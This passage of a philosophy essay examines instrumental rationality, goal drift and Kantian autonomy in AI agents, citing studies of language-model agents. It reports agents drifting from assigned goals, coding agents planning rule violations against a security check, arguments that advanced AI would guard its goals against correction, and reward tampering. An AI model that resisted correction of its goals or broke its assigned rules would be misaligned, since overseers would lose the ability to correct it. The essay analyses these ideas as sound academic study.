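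Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that this rate partly reflects how bad those weeks were, because the models were more likely to notice serious problems. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The models' written reasons suggest that some of them misjudged the means. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had held no stock for two weeks and knew that the port was congested, but it ordered nothing by sea because it was counting on 104 units already in transit, many of which were stuck behind the same congestion. Like a student who wrongly thinks she already knows the material, the model made a bad decision but was not incoherent, because it did not believe that it had to order more.

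### Drifting from an assigned goal

An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it stops pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. They first instructed the models to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Later messages, such as client complaints about low profits, pressured the models to act against this goal without ordering them to change it.

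The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure. When the assigned goal was profit and was stated only briefly in the instructions, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted much less when they were instructed to ignore everything else.

In another experiment, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, more by failing to sell their old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. To test this, they replaced those actions with meaningless text. Drift increased as they added more of it, but most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.

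When Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goals at the end, those that had drifted most were the most likely to name a different goal. GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. If we take its answers at face value, it had changed its end and was pursuing the new one coherently. It had disobeyed its instructions, but Broome's requirement does not forbid dropping an end.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment experiment and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any of the newer models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, some continued in the same direction, while others identified the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively.

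In the hardest version, the newer models had to go back to maximising profit after GPT-4o mini had spent a long period reducing emissions. Most recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the low-emission shares they had inherited, although their instructions explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten rounds.

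These models are the best candidates for means-end incoherence in the studies described here. They named the goal and had information that implied they needed to sell the shares, but they did not sell them. They may have overlooked that implication, though, as Brunero's Alice forgot to form an intention to study. Such an oversight can matter a lot. In a related test, GPT-5-mini fell short of the goal when the instructions left out the point about existing holdings, and followed it fully when they included it.

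In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish deliberate rule-breaking from slips. They gave coding agents twelve tasks and a rule to follow, and put comments in the code that argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini's rule was to favour speed over an extra security check. It always followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule every time, and a second model that read its messages classified the violations as planned. In a different test without hostile comments, agents sometimes broke a rule with no sign of a plan. The researchers thought these violations might be failures of ability. The planned violations look like changes of mind and the unplanned ones like malfunctions, and neither kind is clearly incoherent.

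Agents can work for a long time without drifting from their goals. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested agents that spent hours building computer games, making around a thousand calls to a model in each run. Between 96% and 100% of their operations still served the assigned task. On large projects, gpt-6.1-sol changed its means but never departed from the goal. Its score for following its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the final quarter, mostly because it did additional work that had been approved after it wrote the plan.

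### Incoherence or malfunction?

Raz thinks that the student's incoherence is a sign that her rational capacities are not working well. On this view, a malfunction can also be a case of incoherence. So saying that a jammed ticket machine is broken does not explain why it is not incoherent when it accepts money and prints no ticket.

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), Shea argues that an agent needs representations of goals, ways of working out how to achieve them, and also mechanisms that keep it from undermining with one action what it is trying to achieve with another. If we attribute goals to a system only on the basis of its behaviour, we already assume some coherence, because chaotic behaviour would give us no reason to attribute one goal rather than another. But if goals are real states inside the system, it could have several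 and nothing to make them work together.

On this view, a lapse counts as incoherence only if the system has a mechanism that normally brings its actions into line with its goals and its beliefs about means. The ticket machine has no such mechanism, and Gemma2 probably has a weak one, since it often ignored its own calculations. The case for incoherence is stronger for the models that inherited a portfolio, because they followed their assigned goal almost perfectly in easier conditions. Their failure to sell the shares was an exception to something they could usually do, like the student's evening at the cinema.

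### Which parts correspond

The four parts of the student's case have rough counterparts in these systems.

| Part | Goal-conditioned program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| End | The goal g that guides its actions until the episode ends | A goal that continues to shape its plans |
| Means-end belief | None in a simple policy, but possibly a prediction that the door will stay shut without the key | A judgement that a step is necessary, if it affects what the agent does |
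| Intention | None in a simple policy, but possibly a subgoal that it pursues until it succeeds | A plan that it has made and continues to use |
| Commitment | Nothing clear | Possibly, continued pursuit of a goal under pressure to abandon it |

During an episode, the goal g is the best candidate for an end. Of an autotelic agent's candidate goals, only the selected one guides its actions, so selecting a goal is a little like moving from wanting something to setting out to get it. But guiding behavior is not enough to make something an end, since a thermostat's setting guides what it does and we do not say that the thermostat has set itself to keep the room at 20 degrees. In a language-model agent, the words of an instruction are not enough either. The instruction to reduce emissions was still in GPT-4o mini's context when the model output a different goal.

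An agent's plan is a better candidate for an intention than its probability of taking an action. On Bratman's view, which Ferreira applies to AI agents, people's intentions limit what they go on to consider. Someone who intends to fly to Rome in June stops considering other trips for that week. A robot that steps left with probability 0.95 has not settled anything about its next step. The game-building agents, by contrast, settled on plans in advance and could revise them when the work changed.

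Commitment is the hardest part to find. A goal-conditioned program keeps its goal g for a whole episode, but only because the software does not allow g to change. Nothing in the program competes with g, so keeping it does not require resisting anything. Okcu and colleagues use the term "action commitment" for the point in a model's reasoning after which its preferred move no longer changes, which typically came about halfway through. They use the term only as a label for what they measured. When they inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even where that probability was at least 0.95.

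GPT-5.1 comes closer to being committed, because it returned to its assigned goal after a long record of actions serving a different one. Menon and colleagues also found that a model's readiness to put its original instructions above a user's later ones poorly predicted whether it would resist drift, so GPT-5.1's resistance may not be simple obedience. But training may just have made the assigned goal the strongest influence on what GPT-5.1 did. It would then resemble someone who sticks to her decisions only because no contrary desire has yet been strong enough to change them, and Korsgaard would deny that such a person had willed anything.

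## Whether instrumental reason requires an agent to keep its goals

GPT-5.1 may have returned to its assigned goal only because of its training. But some writers on AI safety expect more capable agents to keep their goals because keeping a goal is a good means of achieving it. If they are right, the instrumental principle may demand more than it seemed to. Martin seemed to satisfy it by giving up each of his ends at the first obstacle, but perhaps it required him to keep his goal of running the marathon, since giving up that goal made him less likely to achieve it.

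### Keeping a goal as a means to it

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how desirable it is to the agent. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted before, so if it can foresee this while it still loves books, it has good reason to guard against the change.

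The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim as part of his instrumental convergence thesis. Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom thinks an intelligent agent could have any goal, from calculating the digits of pi to covering the moon with advertising. But some means, such as surviving, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals, would help with nearly all of them. Bostrom therefore expects a superintelligent agent to pursue these means whatever it ultimately wants.

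Both men say "almost" because there are exceptions. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with one of them. An agent might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if retaliating would badly harm it too, and show this desire to its rivals to deter them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to take on a marketer's goals, and that a defeated military system would rather have some of its goals altered than be destroyed. In these cases the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its present goals. Keeping a goal is therefore a means like any other, and an agent should do it only when it helps.

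### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent is not irrational if it gives up a goal, even when keeping the goal would have helped to achieve it. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Their argument concerns means-rationality and runs roughly as follows:

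1. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has at the time.
2. Until the agent abandons its goal, it can take every means that the goal requires.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer has to take the means to it.
4. So an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality at any time.

Suppose that on Monday night Ronya gives up her goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Tuesday a friend offers her a slice and she declines. She fails by the standard of her old goal, but she no longer has that goal, so she does not fail at anything she is trying to do.

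This is consistent with both Broome's wide-scope requirement, which an agent can satisfy by giving up the end, and the narrow-scope version, so the argument does not depend on which version is correct.

Ends-rationality could give an agent a reason to keep its goals. Someone who believes that killing is wrong has a reason to refuse a drug that would make him want to kill. But his reason comes from what he thinks is wrong with killing, and Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold for an agent with any goals, including goals it has no good reason to have. Southan and colleagues conclude that defenders of the thesis can appeal only to means-rationality. Ends-rationality also would not guarantee that an agent kept its goals, since an agent that assessed its goals might find good reasons to change them.

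### Marian and the button

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why the argument is controversial. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this but does not press the button. She paints until evening, wakes up with no interest in the wall and does something else. According to the timing argument, she is not instrumentally irrational at any point.

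Critics reply that she was irrational on the first day, when she declined to press the button, because she still had the goal and knew that she would not achieve it unless she pressed. Suppose instead that she needed a second tin of paint to finish the wall and that the shop would be closed the next day. She would clearly be irrational if she still intended to finish the wall but did not intend to buy the paint that day, and it is hard to see why the button should be different.

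Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that agents must normally secure the means they will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian has no paint on the second day, she will fail to finish a wall she is trying to finish. If she doesn't have the goal that day, the wall will stay unfinished, but she won't be trying to finish it.

This answer seems mistaken because it makes irrationality depend on whether Marian will later fail at a goal she still has. If a storm ruined the wall on the second day, she would fail without having been irrational. And if she neglected to buy the paint, she would have been irrational even if a neighbour happened to bring some round and she finished the wall. In the paint case, she is already incoherent on the first day, because she intends to finish the wall but not to buy the paint she knows she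 needs. If she intends to finish the wall but not to press the button, she is incoherent in the same way, whatever happens to her goal overnight.

Marian also could not excuse herself by pointing out that the second day's work has not begun. On Sergio Tenenbaum's theory, instrumental requirements arise from what an agent is intentionally doing, rather than from what she intends. Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, objects that someone can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before she has begun to act on it. Marian is already painting the wall, so the requirement seems to apply to her on either view.

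The critics are right about Marian, but this does not show that she has to keep her goal. At noon on the first day, she might look at the wall and decide that it isn't worth another day's work. She would then no longer intend to finish it and would not need the button. Some critics say that even this would be irrational, because she must still have the goal while she is deciding to give it up. But to decide against finishing the wall is to stop intending to finish it, so she need not still have that intention once she has decided. Marian would be instrumentally irrational if she went on pursuing the goal while knowingly letting it slip away, but she can change her mind without being irrational in this way.

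The distinction between changing one's mind and letting a goal lapse matters for AI agents. Omohundro was thinking of systems that can rewrite their own software. Such a system would have to choose the rewrite while its old goal still guided its choices, and the new goal would take effect only afterwards. This is more like Marian's failure to press the button than like Martin's change of heart in bed, so the timing argument is least convincing for these systems.

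### Judging tomorrow by today's goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether an agent would choose such a rewrite depends on how it evaluates the future. This is easiest to see in an example with two periods.

Suppose Marian is a robot that can paint ten square metres of wall a day and scores one point for each. Unless she presses a button, she will wake up on the second day with the goal of sweeping a yard. She will then sweep twelve square metres, scoring one point for each under her new goal.

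| | Day 1 | Day 2, scored by today's goal | Day 2, scored by the goal she will then have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Does not press | 10 | 0 | 12 |

Let u₁ be the utility function Marian has on the first day, u₂ the one she will have on the second, and x₁ and x₂ what happens on each day. She could evaluate her options in two ways:

- By her present goal: u₁(x₁) + u₁(x₂). Pressing scores 10 + 10 = 20 and not pressing scores 10 + 0 = 10, so she presses.
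- By the goal she will have in each period: u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂). Pressing scores 10 + 10 = 20 and not pressing scores 10 + 12 = 22, so she does not press.

An agent that scores each period by the goal it will then have does not always welcome a new goal. If Marian could sweep only eight square metres, not pressing would score 18 and she would press the button after all. She prefers whichever goal will be easier to score well on. (The comparison also assumes that a square metre of swept yard is worth as much as a square metre of blue wall, which is a choice the designer has to make.)

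Everitt and colleagues analyse a more general model, in which the agent can choose any utility function, time goes on for ever and later scores count for less. In their version, a new utility function already applies to the outcome of the action that installs it. They prove different results for three kinds of agent:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by its future utility functions. It can do no better than to adopt one that awards the maximum score whatever happens.
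- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but does not take into account that changing the function would change its behaviour. It is indifferent to such changes and might damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how a change would affect what it does. It makes only changes that leave its actions just as good by its original goal.

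They illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program and receives a reward for winning. The program has a bug that lets the agent replace its own utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would do this and stop caring about chess, but a realistic agent would not, because it would foresee winning fewer games. The result does not rule out a realistic agent tampering with the program so that it reports wins that never happened.

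*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown that an agent that judges changes by its current utility function will not modify that function, assuming it modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent can break ties in any way, and its modifications will still be harmless by its original goal. They conclude that Omohundro's prediction holds for agents that foresee the effects of changing their goals and judge those effects by their current goals.

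Southan and colleagues judge an agent by whether it fails at a goal that it has at the time of the failure. If the robot presses the button, it finishes the wall and has no such failure. If it doesn't press the button, it also has none, because finishing the wall is no longer its goal by the time the wall is left unfinished. The robot may therefore press the button or not. Southan and colleagues are not describing hedonistic agents, because they do not claim that an agent gains anything by giving up a goal.

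But a robot that compared its options like this would not be trying to get the wall painted. It would be trying to avoid failing at whatever it was trying to do, and it could do that by losing the goal just as well as by finishing the wall. Someone who wants the wall to be blue tomorrow evening has to count an unfinished wall as a bad result, even if she expects not to mind it by then. For goals like hers, which are about how things will be at a later time, judging the future by one's present goal seems to be part of having the goal.

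### Gallow on randomly chosen desires

Even a realistic agent sometimes does better by changing its goals, so Everitt and colleagues' result does not show how often agents would want to keep theirs. Gallow addresses that question by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and treating her desires as a random sample from all possible desires. On average, no outcome satisfies her more than any other, and we can't infer anything from how much she wants one outcome about how much she wants the rest.

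Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or change her desires so that she will choose *a*. If she cares only about the prizes, there is a 50% chance that she prefers *b* and so wants to keep her desires. Otherwise she prefers *a* and doesn't care whether her desires change, because she will get *a* either way.

Sia might also care about what her desires are. She then has three outcomes to compare: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. She will keep her desires if either of the first two is the best. Gallow shows that this is more than 50% likely. If her attitudes to the three outcomes all have the same probability distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that she keeps her desires is two thirds.

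Sia is biased towards keeping her desires because changing them would remove one of her options. Gallow finds that, for a similar reason, she is also biased towards choices that leave her more options later. Her best option is more likely to be among those several later options than to be the one she could take now. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He expects the bias to appear in many other decisions too, but he cannot say how often an actual agent would face such decisions.

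Gallow also distinguishes what it would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. It would help him to be a billionaire, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, Sia might find it useful to keep her desires but not worth the effort to protect them. He concludes that his results give at most weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

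Gallow's calculation doesn't settle the dispute about timing, because Sia evaluates every outcome by the desires she has when she chooses. That makes her a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense. If she evaluated the outcome of a change by her new desires instead, we couldn't say what she would do without knowing how well *a* would satisfy them.

### Where a commitment to a goal could come from

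Whether a goal gives an agent a reason to keep it depends partly on what the goal is about. The robot arm that practises stacking blocks scores its success only until the end of the current episode, so pressing a button that preserved this goal for the next episode would not raise its score. Marian's goal concerns the wall tomorrow, so it does give her a reason to press such a button. But she has that reason only while she has the goal, and she may reconsider the goal at any time.

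Korsgaard's account of commitment does little to change this. An agent committed in her sense would resist distraction but might still abandon its goal after deciding it was not worth the means. Omohundro and Bostrom need something stronger, since they expect an agent to protect its goals from its own future changes of mind as well as from interference by others.

A designer could build in a stronger attachment, and human psychology suggests some reasons for doing so. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review the human tendency to persist with a chosen goal even when persisting looks irrational. They suggest that this stubbornness could save mental effort, protect decisions from interference and keep people motivated when rewards are absent. Gallow discusses a similar policy from decision theory, resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best plan at the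 outset and sticks to it even if it no longer looks best later. If Marian were resolute enough to follow her plan after losing interest in the wall, she would not need the button.

Making an agent attached to its goals has drawbacks, though. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent would resist their attempts to correct the mistake. An agent that was supposed to refine its goals as it learned more might modify itself to stop learning. So designers who expect to make mistakes have a reason not to make an agent too attached to its first goal.

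A reason for the end could also give Marian reason to stick to her task, but in a different way. If she has promised her neighbour a blue wall, the promise is a reason to press the button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, the promise is still a reason to pick up the brush on the second day, when she no longer has any goal that instrumental reason could apply to.

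## Whether choosing goals can amount to self-legislation

Marian can lose interest in her wall and take up another project. The robot arm also moves from one goal to another, and AI researchers often call such a system autonomous because nobody outside it picks the next goal. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) quote a 1995 definition on which autonomous agents have goals "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". They think this describes independence rather than autonomy. A pupil who insists that 2 + 2 = 5 and calls this his autonomous choice is independent of his teacher but has misunderstood what autonomy is.

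For Kant, an autonomous agent is subject only to laws that she gives herself as a rational being. Choosing a goal does not look like giving oneself a law, and there is a good argument that it never could be.

### Conditions on top of conditions

The argument has four premises:

1. A goal works as a condition on action. The arm has to pick up a block only if its goal is to stack blocks.
2. The rule by which an agent selects its goals serves a further objective, such as acquiring many skills.
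3. If the agent also selected that objective, this would only add another condition.
4. Self-legislation requires a principle that holds without any condition of this kind.

It follows that an agent does not legislate for itself by choosing goals, however many levels of choice it has.

The first premise needs some care because almost every rule a computer follows is conditional on something. "If someone asks you a question, do not lie" is also conditional, but Kant would still call it categorical because its condition is a circumstance, not an end. The arm's policy depends on both its situation and its goal, but only its dependence on the goal matters here.

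The wording of a rule may not reveal what the rule depends on. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance with hundreds of narrow rules, each telling it to use its siren on a non-emergency trip between two particular places at a certain time of day. These rules seem to mention only circumstances, but they all exist to get patients there faster. Hooker and Kim think we should assess the general plan behind the rules. If every ambulance followed that plan, other drivers would start ignoring sirens, and using them would no longer make trips faster.

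The second premise is true of the arm, whose designer chose learning progress as the measure for selecting goals. It is less obviously true of the 20% of choices the arm makes at random. These random choices also serve a purpose, since they stop the arm from neglecting goals it has not tried enough. But even if they served no purpose, picking a goal at random would not be giving oneself a law.

To test the third premise, suppose that engineers let the arm choose between learning progress and another measure, such as novelty. The arm would need a basis for this choice, and we could ask the same question about that basis. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) takes a related point about commitments from Akeel Bilgrami. Someone may be disposed to become a person who compulsively scrolls through social media, but this does not mean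 she thinks she ought to become one. Adding dispositions of a still higher order would not produce a commitment.

Preferences about preferences have the same weakness. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, describe Sherlock, an addict who wants a drug but does not want to want it. If his only fault is that these preferences conflict, he could correct it just as well by learning to be content with his addiction. His preference about wanting the drug does not have authority over his desire for it merely because it is higher-level.

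An agent's choices might instead trace back to an objective that it cannot change. That objective would apply whatever else the agent chose, but the agent would not have given it to itself. The rules of etiquette also apply to people whatever their ends, and being unable to escape those rules does not amount to self-legislation.

The argument therefore shows that choosing goals is not enough for self-legislation. It does not show that machines are incapable of self-legislation, because it applies equally to people. The student did not give herself a law by deciding to take the exam. If she also refuses to cheat in pursuit of any goal, her refusal is a better candidate for self-legislation, and a machine that chose its own goals might refuse to cheat too. The argument also depends on Kant's demanding idea of autonomy. Street, who thinks people's reasons depend on what they happen to value,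 would see no need for the fourth premise.

### Heteronomous, or not even that

Franz, in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, rejects the common description of AI machines as autonomous because they "operate exclusively by hypothetical imperatives". This seems to make them heteronomous, or governed by something outside their own reason. But Franz doubts that even this term applies, because a heteronomous person could have acted on the categorical imperative instead, whereas AI machines do not seem to choose freely between the two kinds of imperative. He suggests that they may be heteronomous only in a derivative sense, as the tools of beings that set ends.

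In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) likewise think that AI systems follow hypothetical imperatives, which programmers encode to give users pleasure or happiness. They conclude that users' happiness is the external factor determining the machine's "will". But in Kant's examples, a heteronomous person wants something for himself, such as good credit. If only the users stand to gain, the imperative seems to apply to the programmer who wants to please them rather than to the machine, just as a recipe's instructions apply to the cook rather than to the cookbook.

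This supports Franz's derivative sense, at least for simple programs. It is less convincing for an agent like GPT-5.1, which worked out for itself how to return a portfolio to its assigned goal. An employee also pursues ends that others assign her, but she is not a mere tool, because she sets herself to achieve them. So we have to ask whether an AI agent also sets itself to achieve its assigned ends.

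Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, gives a reason to think that a machine's choice of goals does not amount to self-legislation. A machine may have several competing incentives, but it will always act on whichever best satisfies its performance measures, as its programmers arranged. They can program it to do what is right, but not to choose freely to do it because it is right. If so, even hypothetical imperatives may not apply to the machine, because a machine that could not fail to pursue its performance measure would, like Kant's perfectly good will, not need commands.

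However, real systems often fail to do what would score best. Gemma2 calculated which button to press and then usually pressed another one. Wright could call this a malfunction, and it probably was. But if so, the important difference between Gemma2 and the student is that Gemma2 did not will anything, not that its behaviour was inevitable.

### Either it wills its ends or it does not

Korsgaard's account of willing creates a difficulty for Franz's claim that machines are governed only by hypothetical imperatives. The following dilemma is an inference from her account and not an argument of her own:

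1. An AI system either wills its ends or does not.
2. If it wills them, it has committed itself to taking the means. The formal hypothetical imperative then applies to it, and that principle is unconditional.
3. If it does not will them, it has no ends of the kind that hypothetical imperatives presuppose, so it does not follow hypothetical imperatives either.
4. So no AI system is governed by hypothetical imperatives alone.

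The robot arm probably does not will its ends. It picks up a block because its training made that movement likely, and no command to pick up the block applies to it. If GPT-5.1 did will the end of making a profit, it was subject both to the instruction to sell certain shares and to the general principle of taking the means to its ends, which would still have applied if its goal had changed.

Franz could reply that he only meant to deny that machines act on *moral* principles. This would avoid most of the difficulty, because the unconditional principle in the second step is not a moral one, and the Mafioso can follow it in everything he does. Korsgaard's further argument, that an agent with ends is also subject to morality, is much less convincing. So the dilemma counts against Franz's word "exclusively" but not against his main point.

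Kant's division of imperatives may also leave room for an agent that is subject only to hypothetical ones. As Kong emphasises, Kant thought that willing an end already contains willing the means, so he did not need a further law to connect them. An AI agent might be the kind of being he imagined, which reasons skilfully about means but never suspects there is a moral law. It would set itself ends and sometimes fail to take the means to them, but it would not be subject to any command that applies regardless of its ends.

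Whether a purely instrumental agent is possible for Kant depends on how much freedom it takes to set an end. Manna and Nath quote his claim that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same". If an agent needs a free will to set itself an end, then any agent under hypothetical imperatives is also under the moral law. Franz notes a long debate about whether Kant thought that people choose freely when they act on a hypothetical imperative. Kant's division leaves room for a purely instrumental agent only if acting on such an imperative does not require freedom in his full sense.

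The dilemma also treats willing as all or nothing. Chai and Railton (2025) argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that agency has several dimensions, including representation, goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, and that systems can have each to a different degree. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room has a little agency, and a coding agent has much more. If willing also develops gradually, it may be indeterminate whether the instrumental principle applies to some systems, as it may be for a young child who wants a biscuit.

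### Verdicts on one agent

Suppose an AI agent chooses a goal for itself and judges that a step is necessary to reach it. It keeps the goal but does not plan to take the step. Korsgaard, Broome, Kolodny and Bratman developed their accounts with people in mind, but we can work out what each implies about this agent.

| Account | Is the agent irrational? | Does it have reason to be coherent? | Does choosing its goal make it self-legislating? |
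|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Yes, if it wills the goal | Its own commitment binds it | No, it must also act on principles it gives itself |
| Broome | Yes, if it has an intention and beliefs about means | He thinks so but cannot prove it | His account does not say |
| Kolodny | Yes, if it ignores what it believes it has conclusive reason to do | No, not to be coherent as such | His account does not say |
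| Bratman | Yes, if it has an intention and beliefs about means | Only if it can govern itself | No, but the choice may be part of governing itself |

Of the four, only Korsgaard explains the instrumental principle by the agent's autonomy. On Broome's account, an agent could be irrational about means even if it had never chosen a goal or considered a principle. We could therefore learn that an AI agent was instrumentally irrational without learning anything about whether it legislates for itself.

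Self-governance in Bratman's sense is also easier to achieve than self-legislation in Kant's. A woman who thinks over her plans and keeps to them governs herself, even if she has no view about what every rational agent should do. An AI agent that could reconsider its goals and organise its plans around them might govern itself in the same way. Choosing goals could therefore contribute to self-governance, but probably not to self-legislation.

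### Norms that cannot be traded away

An agent might also follow a principle that did not depend on its goals, but its ability to choose goals would not be what made this possible. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained by optimisation cannot follow such principles. In the usual method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to give each answer a single score that reflects their preferences, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

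Sarma thinks an agent governed by norms must meet two conditions. It must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can compensate for crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it detects that it is about to cross one, for some reason other than that stopping has the highest expected score. A single score rules out the first condition. If accuracy is worth 100 points, a system will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma thinks maximisation rules out the second, because the system only moves to the next best option.

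A system that maximises something may not have to treat everything as tradeable. For example, it could rank answers by accuracy and use user satisfaction only to break ties. Sarma objects that such a system must have a threshold at which it stops improving accuracy and turns to satisfaction, and that this shows accuracy is tradeable. But the system would still never let accuracy fall below that threshold, however much doing so would please the user.

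A more serious problem is that Sarma does not distinguish clearly enough between how a system is trained and how it works afterwards. Training adjusts a network to raise its score, but the finished network need not calculate a score when it answers a question. Sarma makes a similar distinction for people, saying that evolution selected them for reproductive success but gave them mechanisms that work by their own logic and do not calculate reproductive success at every moment. Defenders of AI agency can say the same about trained networks. They would still have to show that a network contains a mechanism that respects absolute boundaries, but the network's origin in optimisation does not rule one out.

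Sarma also points out that cleverly worded requests can get models to do things they normally refuse. This suggests that some refusals are only strong preferences. But people also give up their principles under pressure, and Sarma says people keep the capacity to respect a boundary even when they fail to use it. We would need evidence other than these failures to conclude that people have this capacity and models do not.

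Even a system that met both conditions might not legislate for itself. Sarma compares the ability to stop to the way a person pulls her hand from a hot stove without first reasoning that she should. This helps explain how something could interrupt a process without being part of it. But the person doesn't give herself a law by pulling her hand away. Similarly, an alarm that stops a machine from lying need not express a law the machine gives itself.

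### What autonomy would require

Hooker and Kim draw a much more hopeful conclusion from the Kantian idea of autonomy. They argue that a truly autonomous machine could not act unethically:

1. An autonomous action is one that the agent's reasons can explain.
2. An agent's reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
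4. So no autonomous action is unethical.

Hooker and Kim give the example of someone who lies whenever it is convenient. If her reason justifies her lie, it justifies the same lie for everyone in her position. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe such lies, and she would no longer have a reason to tell hers. Hooker and Kim conclude that her reasons are therefore incoherent and do not explain what she does. The argument does not depend on her being human, so the same principle would bind a machine.

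The conclusion of their example is hard to believe. A swindler wants money and expects his victim to trust him, and this explains his lie very well, partly because he knows that most people are not lying. He may be unable to will that everyone act as he does, but we can easily understand why he lied. The third premise uses a much stricter idea of coherence than the second requires.

Hooker and Kim have the same problem that Korsgaard had with failures of willing. If unethical behaviour is never a real action, nobody ever acts wrongly, and we have nothing to blame the swindler for. For the same reason, their argument gives little reassurance about machines. They suggest that we can make machines ethical by making them truly autonomous. But if a machine chose its own goals and deceived people to achieve them, they would have to say that it had not been truly autonomous. We would therefore have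 to know that a machine was ethical before we could know that it was autonomous.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, set out requirements for autonomy that we could check separately. An autonomous agent must be able to generate, modify and prioritise its own goals. It must also have a range of worthwhile options, unlike a man trapped in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink his last drop of water now or later. And it must be able to examine and revise the values that guide its choices. They conclude that current AI systems lack autonomy, and compare them to people whose values result from an oppressive upbringing.

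The arm chooses among goals but cannot revise the measure it uses to choose them, so it would fail the last of these requirements. The comparison with upbringing is less helpful than it looks, because everyone gets her first values from other people. What matters is whether she can later reject them for her own reasons. Formosa and colleagues deny that current systems can do this but say little about how we could tell. They also describe these systems as merely reacting to prompts, which does not fit agents that plan and revise their work for hours.

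They allow that a future system without consciousness could have a limited kind of moral agency. It would use both general moral principles and what it had learned from examples to weigh the considerations in a wide range of new cases. They contrast this with a toaster whose designer added a warning light to prevent burns. The toaster warns people, as a considerate person would, but it has not deliberated about a duty to warn them. A system that did deliberate would be much closer to self-legislation than one that merely chose its goals, though it might still get all its principles from its designers.

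### Reasoning about ends

Some philosophers want machines to assess their own ends but don't expect them to be autonomous in Kant's sense. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, begin with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that designers build machines that try to discover what people want, rather than machines with fixed objectives. These machines would remain uncertain about what people want, so they would always have an incentive to ask for guidance. Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement, but point out that people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. They argue that a machine should be able to judge for itself which ends are good.

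The difference matters for the argument against choosing goals. Russell's machine would adopt new goals as it learned more about people, but always to satisfy their preferences, so its choices would serve a further objective. A machine that could judge whether an end was good would not need such an objective, because it could pursue the end for the reasons in its favour.

Whether this would be self-legislation depends on what reasons are. Parfit, who thought that truths about reasons do not depend on anyone's will, would say that the machine was doing all that a rational agent can do, even though it had not made the law itself. Korsgaard would ask why the machine should care about these truths. Wright and Sparks do not need to settle this, since they say that machines may never be capable of the freedom that Kantian autonomy requires.

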